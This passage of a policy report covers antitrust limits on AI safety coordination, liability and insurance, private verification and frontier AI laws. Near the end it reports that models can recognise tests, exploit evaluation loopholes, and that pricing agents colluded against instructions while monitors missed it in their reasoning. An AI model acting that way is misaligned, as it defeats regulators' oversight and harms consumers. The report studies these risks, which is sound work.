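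Courts judge most other agreements case by case, under the "rule of reason". The plaintiff has to show that the agreement harms competition. The companies can reply that it also helps competition, for example by giving buyers better information. Even then, the plaintiff can win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have done as much good.

In US antitrust law, a benefit to the public does not necessarily count as a benefit to competition. The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to bid against one another on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978 because it implied that competition itself was unreasonable. AI companies defending an agreement to slow a dangerous race would be making much the same argument.

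The court was more receptive in 1999, in a case about a dental association that restricted its members' advertising. It wanted a fuller analysis before condemning the restrictions, because patients find it hard to compare dentists and the restrictions might have helped them by preventing misleading claims. AI companies could similarly argue that a common safety test helps buyers compare products whose reliability they cannot see.

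Courts usually apply the rule of reason to industry standards, but companies can misuse a standard to shut out a rival. In 1980, makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring packed a fire safety association's meeting with new members, who voted to keep plastic pipes out of its code. The Supreme Court later held that the organisers could be liable. Similarly, a standard that required AI developers to monitor every user would have a real safety purpose but would also exclude open-weight models.

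### Which agreements are risky?

The table ranks five possible agreements by legal risk. The ranking is a judgment based on older cases about other industries.

| Agreement | Example | Legal risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing threat information | A company tells its rivals how attackers got past its filters | Low | The companies still compete on products and prices |
| Common tests | All the companies run the same hacking test and publish the results | Low | Buyers learn more, and each company decides how to respond |
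| Common release standard | No company releases a model that fails the test | Moderate | It keeps some products off the market, perhaps a rival's |
| Joint delay | No company releases a new model for 90 days | High | Customers wait longer for better products |
| Limit on the rate of progress | No company more than doubles its training compute in a year | Highest | It restricts competition in research and may have no end date |

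The last two look like restrictions on output because AI companies compete largely by improving their models. Suppose a subscriber gets a better model every three months for a fixed monthly fee. If the companies agree to release one every six months, the subscriber gets four upgrades in two years instead of eight, for the same fee.

The companies' incentives do not help a judge tell a safety agreement from a cartel. Whether two airlines agree to run fewer flights or two AI companies agree to be careful, each company earns more if both keep the agreement, and each is tempted to cheat. The agreements differ in how they affect other people, since fewer flights hurt passengers, while slower AI development might protect even people who have never used AI. The engineers' case makes it hard for a court to give that protection any weight.

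The US government has challenged agreements about the pace of technology before. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the main American carmakers for allegedly agreeing to hold back pollution controls, and the companies settled by accepting a ban on such agreements. The carmakers were accused of delaying a safeguard, whereas AI companies would be delaying a product to allow time for safeguards to be developed. The AI companies would have a better motive, but their agreement would also end competition in research.

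A company that slows down on its own, as Anthropic did in November, makes no agreement with competitors and so needs no exemption from competition law. Inviting METR to evaluate its models doesn't restrain trade either. The legal risk would rise if an evaluator working with several companies told one about another's release plans.

### The Schiff–Banks bill

In July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). In a summary, Schiff's office (2026) presents the bill mainly as a defence against distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of another developer's model. According to the summary, Anthropic caught Chinese labs using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models.

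The bill would let companies share information and help one another deal with specified security risks. It would also let them agree to delay or limit the development, training or release of AI if they first gave the Justice Department written notice of the risk and the proposed restriction. The risks include biological and cyber weapons, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, AI that escapes human control, and AI that improves itself in a way that could lead to any of these. The list covers most of Amodei's concerns, but not job losses or sycophancy.

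The exemption would give companies only limited protection. Customers could still sue, and the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and almost entirely for security reasons. That might be hard for a company that saved billions of dollars on computing during a joint delay. The Justice Department could also ask a court to stop a delay that was likely to increase the overall risks, for example by letting a hostile country catch up.

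The bill is permissive in other ways. The companies would not have to wait for the department's approval, and their notices would stay secret, so customers might never learn that an agreement existed. The bill's explicit ban on boycotts applies only to its information-sharing section, so companies that agreed to withhold their models from a business they considered unsafe might be able to claim protection.

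Both houses sent the bill to their judiciary committees, according to PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th)* and *H.R. 9914 (119th)*, and it does not appear to have moved since. Its supporters had another route in the annual defence bill. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, describe it as one of the few bills that Congress must pass, which makes it attractive to anyone with an AI proposal. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in that bill earlier in the year. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on December 8 but did not say in its announcement whether the text still included the exemption.

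### The subscribers' lawsuit

The four plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent other paying subscribers nationwide. They sued on September 18 in a federal court in northern California (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They claim that Amodei's essay, and the replies that Altman, Musk and Hassabis posted the same day, amounted to an agreement that progress should be "slower than competition would otherwise produce".

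The plaintiffs' main difficulty will be proving an agreement. The Supreme Court held in 2007 that similar behaviour by rivals is not enough by itself, and that a complaint must contain facts that suggest an agreement. Musk's statement that "Dario is right" does not commit him to anything. OpenAI kept releasing models that autumn, and Anthropic announced its delay alone, 11 weeks after the essay. Private messages in which the companies discussed release dates would make the case much stronger.

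A company can get into trouble for proposing an agreement even if its rivals turn it down. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law alongside the Justice Department, has taken action against companies for publicly inviting a competitor to collude. A developer that offers to pause if its rivals do the same should therefore word the offer carefully. Asking the government for a rule is much safer, because US law generally lets competitors lobby together, even for laws that would reduce competition. The plaintiffs say they do not object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption.

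The possible damages explain why company lawyers take even a doubtful case seriously. If a slowdown cost 50 million subscribers $2 a month each for three months, they would lose $300 million, and the companies would owe triple that, or $900 million. The court does not appear to have ruled on the claims as of early December 2026.

### Do companies need an exemption?

Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* makes the case for the bill, which a group its authors work with helped to shape. It argues that the law is too unclear for a company's lawyers to let its researchers simply call their counterparts at a rival when they find a dangerous flaw. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, testified that antitrust concerns had kept its members from even discussing how to counter distillation.

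Much of this evidence comes from companies and their representatives, who would benefit from an exemption. Just Security acknowledges that commercial and personal rivalries also keep the companies from coordinating. Still, the subscribers' lawsuit makes the lawyers' caution easier to believe.

The argument is stronger for joint delays, which may be illegal rather than just legally uncertain. An executive order asks developers to give the government 30 days with a new model before they release it. Suppose several companies are willing to allow 90 days, but each fears losing customers if it does so alone. The obvious solution to this assurance game is for the companies to agree on 90 days, but antitrust law may forbid that.

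Others think existing law allows companies enough coordination, and Altman saw no need to wait for an exemption. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that companies can already use several legal routes, with different levels of protection and oversight. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of antitrust experts about this. Most of those it quotes in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, and one pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications".

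The two sides are partly talking about different things. OpenAI can bring in evaluators without asking its rivals, so Altman's remark is little evidence of whether the companies could lawfully delay their models together. Amodei asked only for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". But Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

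"Moat-digging" means building barriers that protect a business from competitors. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, similarly objected that there was "no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate outside antitrust law. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse". In June, the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, had described the market for language models as "so competitive right now" (MLex, 2026). He was discussing takeovers, not an exemption, but an official who sees the market that way is likely to regard a joint slowdown as a loss to customers.

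An exemption could entrench the leading companies, depending on what they agreed to do with it. A delay by the leaders alone would help their followers. The best open-weight model is only about three months behind, so a joint 90-day delay could erase almost the whole lead. A common release standard is more worrying, because the leaders could write requirements that only a large company can afford to meet. Regular safety meetings could also give them a chance to discuss prices or release dates.

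### Guidance, letters and supervised talks

The quickest alternative is for the Justice Department and the FTC to state publicly what they consider lawful. They withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in late 2024 and have since asked for comments on a replacement. In 2014 they announced that antitrust law should not block companies from sharing information about cyber threats. But such a statement does not bind customers or state governments, who can still sue. Congress went further in 2015 and passed a law to protect this kind of sharing. That law's future is now in some doubt. ArcaMax reported in June that political objections were holding up its long-term renewal.

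Companies can also describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge it. The FTC offers similar advisory opinions. Both often take months, which is too slow for a security flaw that attackers could exploit immediately. When the Covid-19 pandemic began in 2020, the agencies promised to answer requests related to it within seven days. A similar promise for AI would address much of the concern about delay, though a letter does not protect a company from private lawsuits either.

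Government-supervised talks can offer more protection. Under the Defense Production Act, the government can sponsor a voluntary agreement between competitors for national defence, and companies that follow it gain a defence against antitrust claims. The attorney general must first find that no option less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose, and officials supervise the meetings. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment. It suits a joint delay better than the Schiff–Banks bill because someone outside the companies has to agree that the delay is necessary. But it depends on an administration that wants the agreement, and the current administration has dismissed the idea as a way for companies to shield themselves from competition.

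Guidance is probably enough for sharing threat information and running common tests, which are likely to be legal already. But it cannot legalize an agreed delay that violates competition law. Companies would need a statute that protects such an agreement, or one that requires the delay so that they don't need to agree on it.

### How EU law differs

The EU treaty explicitly bans agreements that limit "technical development", so a joint slowdown would be at least as suspect in Europe. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel emissions beyond what the law required. The Commission did not object to some of the companies' other technical cooperation, such as a standard design for the opening where drivers add the cleaning fluid.

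But the treaty contains a general exception that US law lacks. Companies can defend an agreement that promotes technical or economic progress if customers get a fair share of the benefit, the restrictions go no further than necessary, and substantial competition remains. Under guidelines from 2023, wider benefits such as cleaner air can count if the customers share in them. AI companies could argue that their customers would be among the victims of a catastrophe, though they would have to prove that the delay made one less likely. Since they sell the same models in Europe and the US, they would need this argument even if Congress passed an exemption.

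## Can liability and insurance make companies pay for the risks they create?

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm to someone else. A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to be careful whether or not its rivals are. In the two-company game, both companies rush when an accident costs each of them 20. Suppose the same accident also does 100 of damage to outsiders. Without liability, the companies don't pay for that damage, so they still rush. If a court makes them split the cost of the damage, an accident costs each of them 70, and each does better by being careful even if its rival rushes. Charging only the company at fault would work better, because a careful company would not pay for its rival's accident.

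Liability doesn't require lawmakers to specify precautions in advance, which helps when companies understand the technology better than officials do. But it only works if victims notice the harm, sue and prove their case, and the company has enough money to pay the damages.

### How much checking does liability buy?

Checking AI work can benefit companies that did not pay for it, because they can copy the tools and learn from the mistakes of those that did. Catalini and colleagues, who model the cost of doing and checking tasks, give a condition for how much checking each deployer will then do:

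κ′(v) = ϑ(1 − τ)L_a · ∂s_v/∂𝒱

- v is one deployer's checking effort, and 𝒱 is the combined effort of all deployers.
- κ(v) is the cost of that effort, and κ′(v) is the cost of a little more of it.
- ϑ is the share of the harm to society that the deployer has to pay for, from 0 to 1.
- τ is the agents' alignment, so 1 − τ measures how far they stray from what people intended.
- L_a is the amount of work agents do.
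- s_v is the share of that work someone can afford to check, and ∂s_v/∂𝒱 is how much this share rises with a little more combined effort.

The left side is what a little more checking costs the deployer, and the right side is what it saves them. The best level of checking for society is the one a deployer would choose if ϑ were 1.

Suppose κ(v) = v²/2, so κ′(v) = v. Take τ = 0.9 and L_a = 100, as in the earlier example, and let each unit of effort raise s_v by 0.1. A unit of effort then prevents 0.1 × 100 × 0.1 = 1 unit of harm, and the condition becomes v = ϑ.

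| Share of harm the deployer pays for (ϑ) | Checking effort (v) | Harm prevented minus cost of checking |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.095 |

A deployer that bears half the harm does half as much checking as one that bears all of it. But society loses only a quarter of the net benefit, because the checks the deployer drops are the most expensive. Even a weak liability rule can therefore be worth having.

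The condition conflicts with the assumptions behind it. Catalini and colleagues assume a continuum of deployers, so each is too small to affect the total. One deployer's extra checking then leaves 𝒱 and s_v unchanged, which means it prevents no harm and saves the deployer nothing. Each deployer would therefore do no checking, even with ϑ at 1.

The condition does hold for a few large companies whose efforts add up, if ϑ is each company's share of the total bill. Ten equal companies that together paid for all the harm would each have a ϑ of 0.1, and each would do a tenth of the checking that is best for society. The problem also disappears if a company's checks catch errors in its own work and it pays for those errors. In a version of this that Catalini and colleagues use elsewhere in their paper, even a small company checks as much as it should if it pays for all the harm it does.

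In practice, some checking of AI work protects a single customer, such as reviewing a contract, and some protects everyone, such as discovering how to catch a deceptive agent. Liability can give a company enough reason to do the first kind, but the company will still spend too little on the second unless others share the cost.

### Negligence and strict liability

Under a negligence rule, a company pays for harm it causes only if it failed to take reasonable care, whereas under strict liability it pays however careful it was.

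The American judge Learned Hand proposed judging negligence by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would be expected to prevent. Suppose a $1 million safety test would cut the chance of a $500 million accident by one percentage point. The test would prevent $5 million of harm on average, so a company that skipped it would be negligent.

In practice, courts tend to compare a company with the rest of its industry, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025). If no developer runs the $1 million test, one that skips it may owe no damages. Competition that lowers every company's standards therefore also lowers the standard a court will apply. Under strict liability, a developer saves money by running the test even if nobody else does. The developer also has a reason to limit how widely it deploys a risky system, because each extra use adds to its expected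 liability.

A negligence rule also rewards companies for making carelessness harder to prove. Trout cites research finding that cyber insurers hired lawyers who hid damaging information about their clients.

Strict liability can discourage useful products, since a company pays for all the harm to outsiders but cannot charge them for the benefits they receive. Trout would apply strict liability only to a narrow set of catastrophic accidents that hurt people other than the developer's customers. The developer alone would be liable, up to a fixed limit.

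### Harm that lawsuits miss

If an AI system overcharges ten million people by $3 each, it does $30 million of harm, but nobody will sue over $3. A group lawsuit can solve this only if someone notices the error. When harm has many causes, there may be nobody to sue. Trout's example is newsroom closures across the United States, which social media algorithms and changes in advertising both helped cause.

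Delays in lawsuits also weaken both rules. Workers inhaled asbestos in the 1950s and 1960s, and the most expensive lawsuits came decades later. A manager who expects to leave before the lawsuits has little reason to spend money on safety.

Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness, but a victim still has to prove who caused the harm. That may be impossible if AI agents from a dozen companies together cause freight bookings to collapse while each agent follows its instructions.

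Neither strict liability nor negligence can make a company pay money it does not have. Suppose a company worth $20 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing a $100 billion disaster. The expected loss is $1 billion a year for society but only $200 million for the company. A precaution that cost $300 million a year and halved the risk would save society $500 million a year. The company would still refuse it, because it would save the company only $100 million a year under strict liability, and $200 million under negligence even if it protected the company from every claim.

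Trout does not think companies' inability to pay for large accidents is the main problem in frontier AI. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each survive a bill of $20 billion, about the most that insurers will cover for one company. In 2025 such a bill could have bankrupted many smaller developers, though Anthropic might have been able to raise the money from investors. Trout doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. The race for customers, overconfidence, and the temptation to rely on other companies' safety research all seem more important.

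If Trout is right about those two leaders, the threat of a lawsuit may not change their behaviour much either. An insurer can influence them in another way, by refusing to cover a company before anything goes wrong.

### When insurers reduce risk and when they only price it

Insurance replaces a rare, enormous bill with a regular premium. If safer companies pay lower premiums, a company has a reason to reduce its risks now. But an insured company may also take less care because someone else will pay, which economists call moral hazard. Insurance makes the public safer only if the insurer's influence outweighs this effect.

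Trout finds that insurers work hardest to prevent losses when they have a few large customers, specialise in one industry and face little competition. In a competitive market, an insurer that pays to make a customer safer may lose that customer to a rival offering a lower premium. Big American car insurers overcame this by jointly funding an institute that rates how well cars protect people in a crash. Insurers can also make individual customers safer. In one American study, drivers who let their insurer monitor them in exchange for a possible discount became 30% safer.

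When policies are small and numerous, an insurer can offer limited cover and wait to see what claims come in. It then prices the risk without doing much to reduce it. Studies of pollution insurance fit this pattern. Cover for frequent, minor pollution sometimes seems to have made companies less careful, while cover for rare disasters such as oil spills seems to have made them safer.

*AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) reports that owners of commercial buildings in disaster-prone areas have fitted new roofs to lower their premiums. An insurer can inspect a roof, but it has trouble judging how likely an AI model is to fail. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff expect insurers to base premiums on a developer's size and industry instead, which would make wide deployment more expensive without rewarding better safeguards. Trout replies that insurers can insist on particular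 protections, as cyber insurers do when they require customers to use a second login step. This works only if insurers know which protections are effective, and nobody yet has a comparable protection against misaligned models.

Tomei and colleagues also warn that many businesses depend on the same few models. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million claim. If the claims are unrelated, the insurer pays about $10 million a year and very rarely more than $20 million. If all 1,000 businesses use the same model, and its failures affect either all of them or none, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The average annual payout is the same, but the insurer needs far more money in reserve.

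### What insurers cover and what courts have decided

At the end of 2025, businesses could buy insurance for AI errors from startups such as Armilla, Testudo and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, and from older insurers such as Chubb and Munich Re. These policies covered small and medium-sized failures that hurt a product's users. Microsoft, OpenAI and Adobe had also promised to cover some customers' legal costs if the output of their AI products infringed copyright.

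Catalini and colleagues expect sellers of agents to compete mainly on such guarantees. They also expect the business to go to a few companies rich enough to honor them.

Most ordinary business policies have not mentioned AI, which often helps the customer because American courts tend to interpret unclear wording against the insurer. Insurers have begun to remove this ambiguity. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

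Insurance covers almost none of the worst cases. According to Trout, existing policies nearly always exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure.

Insurers also want to know who will be liable. Hadfield and Freedman argue in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* that insurers cannot price AI risk until the government has settled this. The early rulings mostly concern chatbots and other simple tools. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website's chatbot gave the passenger wrong information about refunds, rejecting the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. That year a federal judge in California let job applicants pursue a discrimination claim against Workday, whose software screens candidates for employers. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a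 lawsuit over a teenager's suicide proceed against Character.AI.

The two American decisions only let the cases continue. None of the three rulings addresses who pays when an autonomous agent breaks into a third party's network, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face. Trout wrote in December 2025 that there was virtually no case law on catastrophic AI risks.

### How nuclear operators share the bill

Insurers also refused to cover nuclear power at first, and American utilities were reluctant to build plants without insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 steered claims towards plant operators, required them to buy insurance and committed government money to larger losses. Insurers formed a pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), so that one accident would not ruin any of them.

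In 1975 Congress added a second layer, funded by the operators. Since 2024, the first layer has covered $500 million per site, and operators can owe up to about $158 million per reactor toward the second. With about 95 reactors, the second layer comes to roughly $15 billion. If an accident cost $2 billion, the insurers would pay the first $500 million. All the operators would share the other $1.5 billion, at about $16 million per reactor, regardless of which site had the accident. The law caps the industry's liability at the two layers combined, and Congress would have to decide how to handle any further losses.

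American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and charges more for riskier ones. It also seems to have judged the danger well. A 1981 study inferred from its premiums that insurers expected a serious accident about once in every 400 years of running a reactor. A government report had estimated one in every 20,000 years, and later accident records were closer to the insurers' estimate.

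The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 happened despite this insurance. Trout points out that the second layer had not made operators police one another, perhaps because they would pay only after an accident. When the operators saw how much one company's accident could hurt all of them, they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect and grade plants. They also founded Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual (an insurer owned by its customers). NEIL insures only INPO members and uses INPO's inspections in setting premiums.

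INPO relies mostly on peer pressure, but it also benefits from the federal regulator's power to take away a plant's licence. It once got a plant owner's two top executives fired by leaking damaging information to the regulator.

The precedent is weaker for AI in several ways. NEIL mainly covers operators' own losses, such as damage to their plants, which they already had their own reasons to prevent. Many utilities had regional monopolies, so they could share safety methods without helping a competitor. Splitting a $15 billion bill among five AI developers would cost each $3 billion, and the same flaw might affect several of them at once.

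### Compulsory cover for frontier developers

Trout proposes requiring only the most advanced developers to buy insurance, and only against specified catastrophes. Each would need at least about $2 billion of cover, with no exclusions for critical infrastructure, weapons of mass destruction or the system-wide effects of agents. The insurer would need a high rating for financial strength. Developers could not use a captive, an insurer owned by the business it insures, because it would have little independence.

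A weaker law might require many AI businesses to carry $100 million of cover each and let insurers exclude catastrophes. Trout thinks this would achieve little, since the largest companies would insure themselves through captives and insurers would put little effort into each of the others.

Insurers told Trout that they might offer a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover, at annual premiums of 6% to 10% of the amount covered. They would probably offer none beyond $500 million. At a 10% premium, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year, which the largest developers could afford. To make that much cover available, Trout proposes encouraging developers to form a mutual insurer, and threatening to make the insurance industry create a pool if they don't. A single insurer for all AI developers could also pay for safety research that benefits every developer, which liability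 alone does not encourage enough.

Compulsory cover would still fall far short of the largest losses. In the example of the $20 billion company, $2 billion of cover would add little to the amount at stake. Even with $20 billion of extra cover, the company and its insurer would together lose only $40 billion in the $100 billion disaster. Halving the risk would then save them $200 million a year, less than the $300 million it costs. The proposal therefore depends on the insurer insisting on precautions that premiums alone would not justify.

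A mutual owned by the AI companies might be reluctant to insist. It could also set terms that smaller rivals could not meet, and it might need protection from competition law. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which did not fund the research but could benefit from a larger insurance market.

### Why disclosure and certification cannot replace liability

Disclosure provides facts that insurers can use but most customers cannot, such as how often a model failed a test. Certification turns these facts into a verdict that more buyers understand. Neither does much for people harmed by a product they never chose, but liability can make the product's maker take their losses into account.

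Zhang and colleagues conclude that these measures are "not interchangeable". In the earlier quality-trap example, the reliable model prevents errors that would cost each user 10, but it earns 2 less per sale than the ordinary one because only 20% of customers understand its certificate. Better certification removes this disadvantage if it helps enough customers understand the certificate.

Liability can solve the problem even if the share stays at 20%. If the maker of the ordinary model had to pay for half of the errors, at a cost of 5 per user, it would earn more by selling the reliable one. But if users noticed and proved only one error in ten, full liability for those errors would cost it only 1 per user, and it would keep selling the ordinary model. Liability is therefore weakest where results are hard to check, and certification is most useful there, as long as buyers understand it.

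### Private verification bodies

Hadfield and Freedman want to link certification to liability. Under their plan, the government would set the goals AI developers must meet, such as limiting the risk of biological weapons, and license private "independent verification organizations" to test whether developers had met them. Several organisations would compete to verify each goal using their own methods, and the government could withdraw the licence of any that lost its independence or used outdated methods. Freedman runs Fathom, an organisation that promotes this model.

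A bill in Ohio would give developers a reason to have a licensed body verify them. Courts would presume that a verified developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. Insurers could also charge verified developers less, and large customers could require verification before buying.

The presumption would weaken the incentive that liability provides. Suppose it cut a victim's chance of winning a deserved claim from 80% to 40%. The developer's ϑ would halve, and so would its checking in the earlier example. The verifier's tests would have to be good enough to make up for this. Trout also doubts that there is much need for SB 813, a similar bill in California, because companies are already starting to certify and insure ordinary AI products without it.

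Developers might also shop for the most lenient verifier. If one passed 60% of models and another 90%, most developers would prefer the second, and the first would have to relax its tests or lose business. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated the mortgage bonds they sold, and many of the ratings proved far too generous. The threat of losing its licence would deter a verifier from obvious abuses, but officials might need years to notice that its tests were too easy.

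The government could choose the verifier instead. In an experiment in Gujarat, India, published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned pollution auditors to factories, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their work. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. Under a similar system for AI, verifiers could still compete for licences, but they would no longer gain customers by being lenient.

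## What can binding rules do, within a country and between countries?

A law can protect a careful company from losing business to a careless rival by requiring both to be careful. In the two-company game with an accident cost of 20, a company whose rival is careful gets 6 by being fast and 5 by being careful. If the law fines any company that is fast, a company that expects its rival to obey will do better by obeying too, as long as the expected fine (the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it) is more than 1.

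A company needs a stronger deterrent if it expects its rival to break the law. It gets 2 by being fast against a fast rival and 0 by being careful, so the expected fine has to exceed 2. If regulators catch one offender in four, the fine itself must be more than 8. An expected fine of 1.5 would turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which each company obeys only if it thinks the other will. Punishing the first offender quickly could then matter a good deal, because it changes what the others expect.

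Both companies gain from a law that works. But if the law covers only one of them, that company gets 0 while its rival gets 6, so a law needs to cover nearly all competitors. Regulators also have to be able to detect breaches, and the expected penalty must exceed the gain from a breach. The laws passed so far only partly meet these conditions.

### The laws in Europe and the American states

By December 2026, the EU and California had rules in force for developers of the most capable models. New York and Illinois had passed laws that would take effect in January 2027.

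| Law | Who must comply | Main duties | Start date | How officials check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (rules for general-purpose models) | Any company that supplies such a model in the EU, with extra duties for the most powerful (in general, those that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train) | Document the model; for the most powerful, also test it, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | The European Commission can demand documents and test models itself |
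| California's SB 53 | Developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, with the main duties only for those with annual revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical incidents within 15 days | January 2026 | Incident reports to the state, and legal protection for whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 | Registration with the state, and incident reports |
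| Illinois's SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Similar to New York's, plus an independent audit every year | January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Independent auditors |

SB 53 requires a company to follow the safety framework it writes for itself, but sets no minimum that every company must meet. A company can weaken its rules later if it publishes the change and its reasons. Anthropic, for example, dropped its duty to pause in February 2026, a month after the law took effect. The law is more useful against a company that leaves its rules in place and ignores them, as xAI appeared to do in 2025 when it released a model that exceeded the company's own limit on lying.

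The EU comes closer to a common minimum, because every developer of a very powerful model has to assess and reduce the risks. Its rules also have wider coverage: they apply to American and Chinese companies that supply models in Europe, and the exemption for open-source models does not extend to the most powerful ones. The state laws spare developers below a revenue threshold, but a small developer can still publish a dangerous model.

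California's SB 53 covers models that a company uses only internally better than the EU's AI Act does. SB 53 requires large developers to assess the risk of catastrophe from internal use and send summaries to the state, while the AI Act largely excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market. This difference could be important because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were not on sale.

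The maximum fines differ widely. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation. New York's limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Suppose a developer with annual revenue of $60 billion could release a model six weeks early by skipping required tests, and that this would raise its revenue by 5% during those weeks. It would gain about $350 million. A fine of $1 million would take away 0.3% of that gain, even if the state were certain to impose it. The EU's maximum fine would be $1.8 billion, which would deter the company if it thought the chance of paying was more than about one in five. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale, and losing the European market for a few months might cost the company more than the fine.

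Fines under the American laws would by themselves do little to deter a company that stood to gain hundreds of millions of dollars. But a proven breach could also help victims sue the company or put off large customers.

### Congress has not set a national minimum

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed any of the bills aimed at frontier AI, including the FRONTIER Act. The most restrictive, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would outlaw AI that far surpasses people and pause the development of advanced AI. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September. A much narrower bill, which OpenAI backs, would require embedded evaluators.

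In June, Amodei had asked for something between these two. Axios reports that he wanted the government to go beyond President Trump's executive order and require companies to test their models for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. ABC News lists pushback from Trump among the obstacles to a coordinated slowdown. In December 2025, Trump also told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, so even the existing American minimum may not last.

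### Passing a test without being safe

A strict law still achieves little if a company can pass its tests with an unsafe product. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, study a regulator that can see a model's outputs but not how it works. The regulator wants to keep out every company that breaks the rules without driving away those that follow them. Singh and colleagues prove that this is possible only if no mixture of failing models can pass. (In mathematical terms, the set of results that break the rules must be closed and convex.)

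Suppose a law requires a model to block more than 80% of dangerous hacking requests and more than 80% of dangerous biology requests. A company has two models, and both fail.

| | Hacking requests blocked | Biology requests blocked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100% | 70% | Fails |
| Model B | 70% | 100% | Fails |
| Each request goes to A or B at random | 85% | 85% | Passes |

The company has passed without improving either model. An attacker can keep repeating a biology question until it reaches model A, so the mixture doesn't deserve to pass just because it blocks 85% of requests.

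Each requirement in this example would work by itself, because no mixture of models that fail the hacking test could pass it. The problem arises from requiring both. Regulators often write checklists like this, and Singh and colleagues warn that a list of tests can be gamed even when each test is sound on its own.

A cautious regulator would reject any result that a mixture of failing models could produce. In the example, a product would pass only if its two scores averaged more than 90%. An honest company with a single model that blocked 85% of both kinds of request would fail, because its results would look the same as the mixture's. Alternatively, the regulator could set a minimum for the average score alone. A mixture's average can never be higher than that of its best component, but a model could make up for weak protection against biological misuse with strong protection against hacking.

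Singh and colleagues also propose making companies bet on their own products. A company pays an entry fee and chooses a licence that lets it earn more the better its product does in tests. The regulator designs the licences so that a company that breaks the rules cannot expect to earn back its fee. Such a company should then choose to stay out of the market, without the regulator having to prove that its product is bad.

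They tried this on two models that classified birds in photographs as land birds or water birds. In the training photographs, 95% of the water birds appeared against water, so a model could score well by relying on the background. The first model had learned this shortcut, while the second model's developers had used a training method that discouraged it. The entry fee was 15, and a licence could be worth at most 250. With more test photographs, the value of the second model's licence rose to 250, while the first's never covered the fee. Most of the difference came from hard cases such as water birds on land, so a regulator that tested only typical cases would have missed most of it.

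This scheme assumes that a product behaves the same way in tests as in use. In 2015 American regulators found that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and cut pollution only during the test. AI models can sometimes distinguish tests from real use, and may also behave better in tests without anyone having planned it. Bengio and colleagues report that models have also begun to exploit loopholes in evaluations more often.

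Reading a model's explanation of its behaviour may not reveal whether it is colluding. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) describes agents, built on the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, that set prices for competing sellers in a simulated market. The agents tended to keep prices high without any agreement, even when instructed not to collude. The researchers could also push an agent towards collusion or fierce competition without another AI model detecting this from the agent's written reasoning. They therefore propose requiring such agents to pass tests of their behaviour in realistic markets before businesses can use them to set prices.

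### Required beta testing

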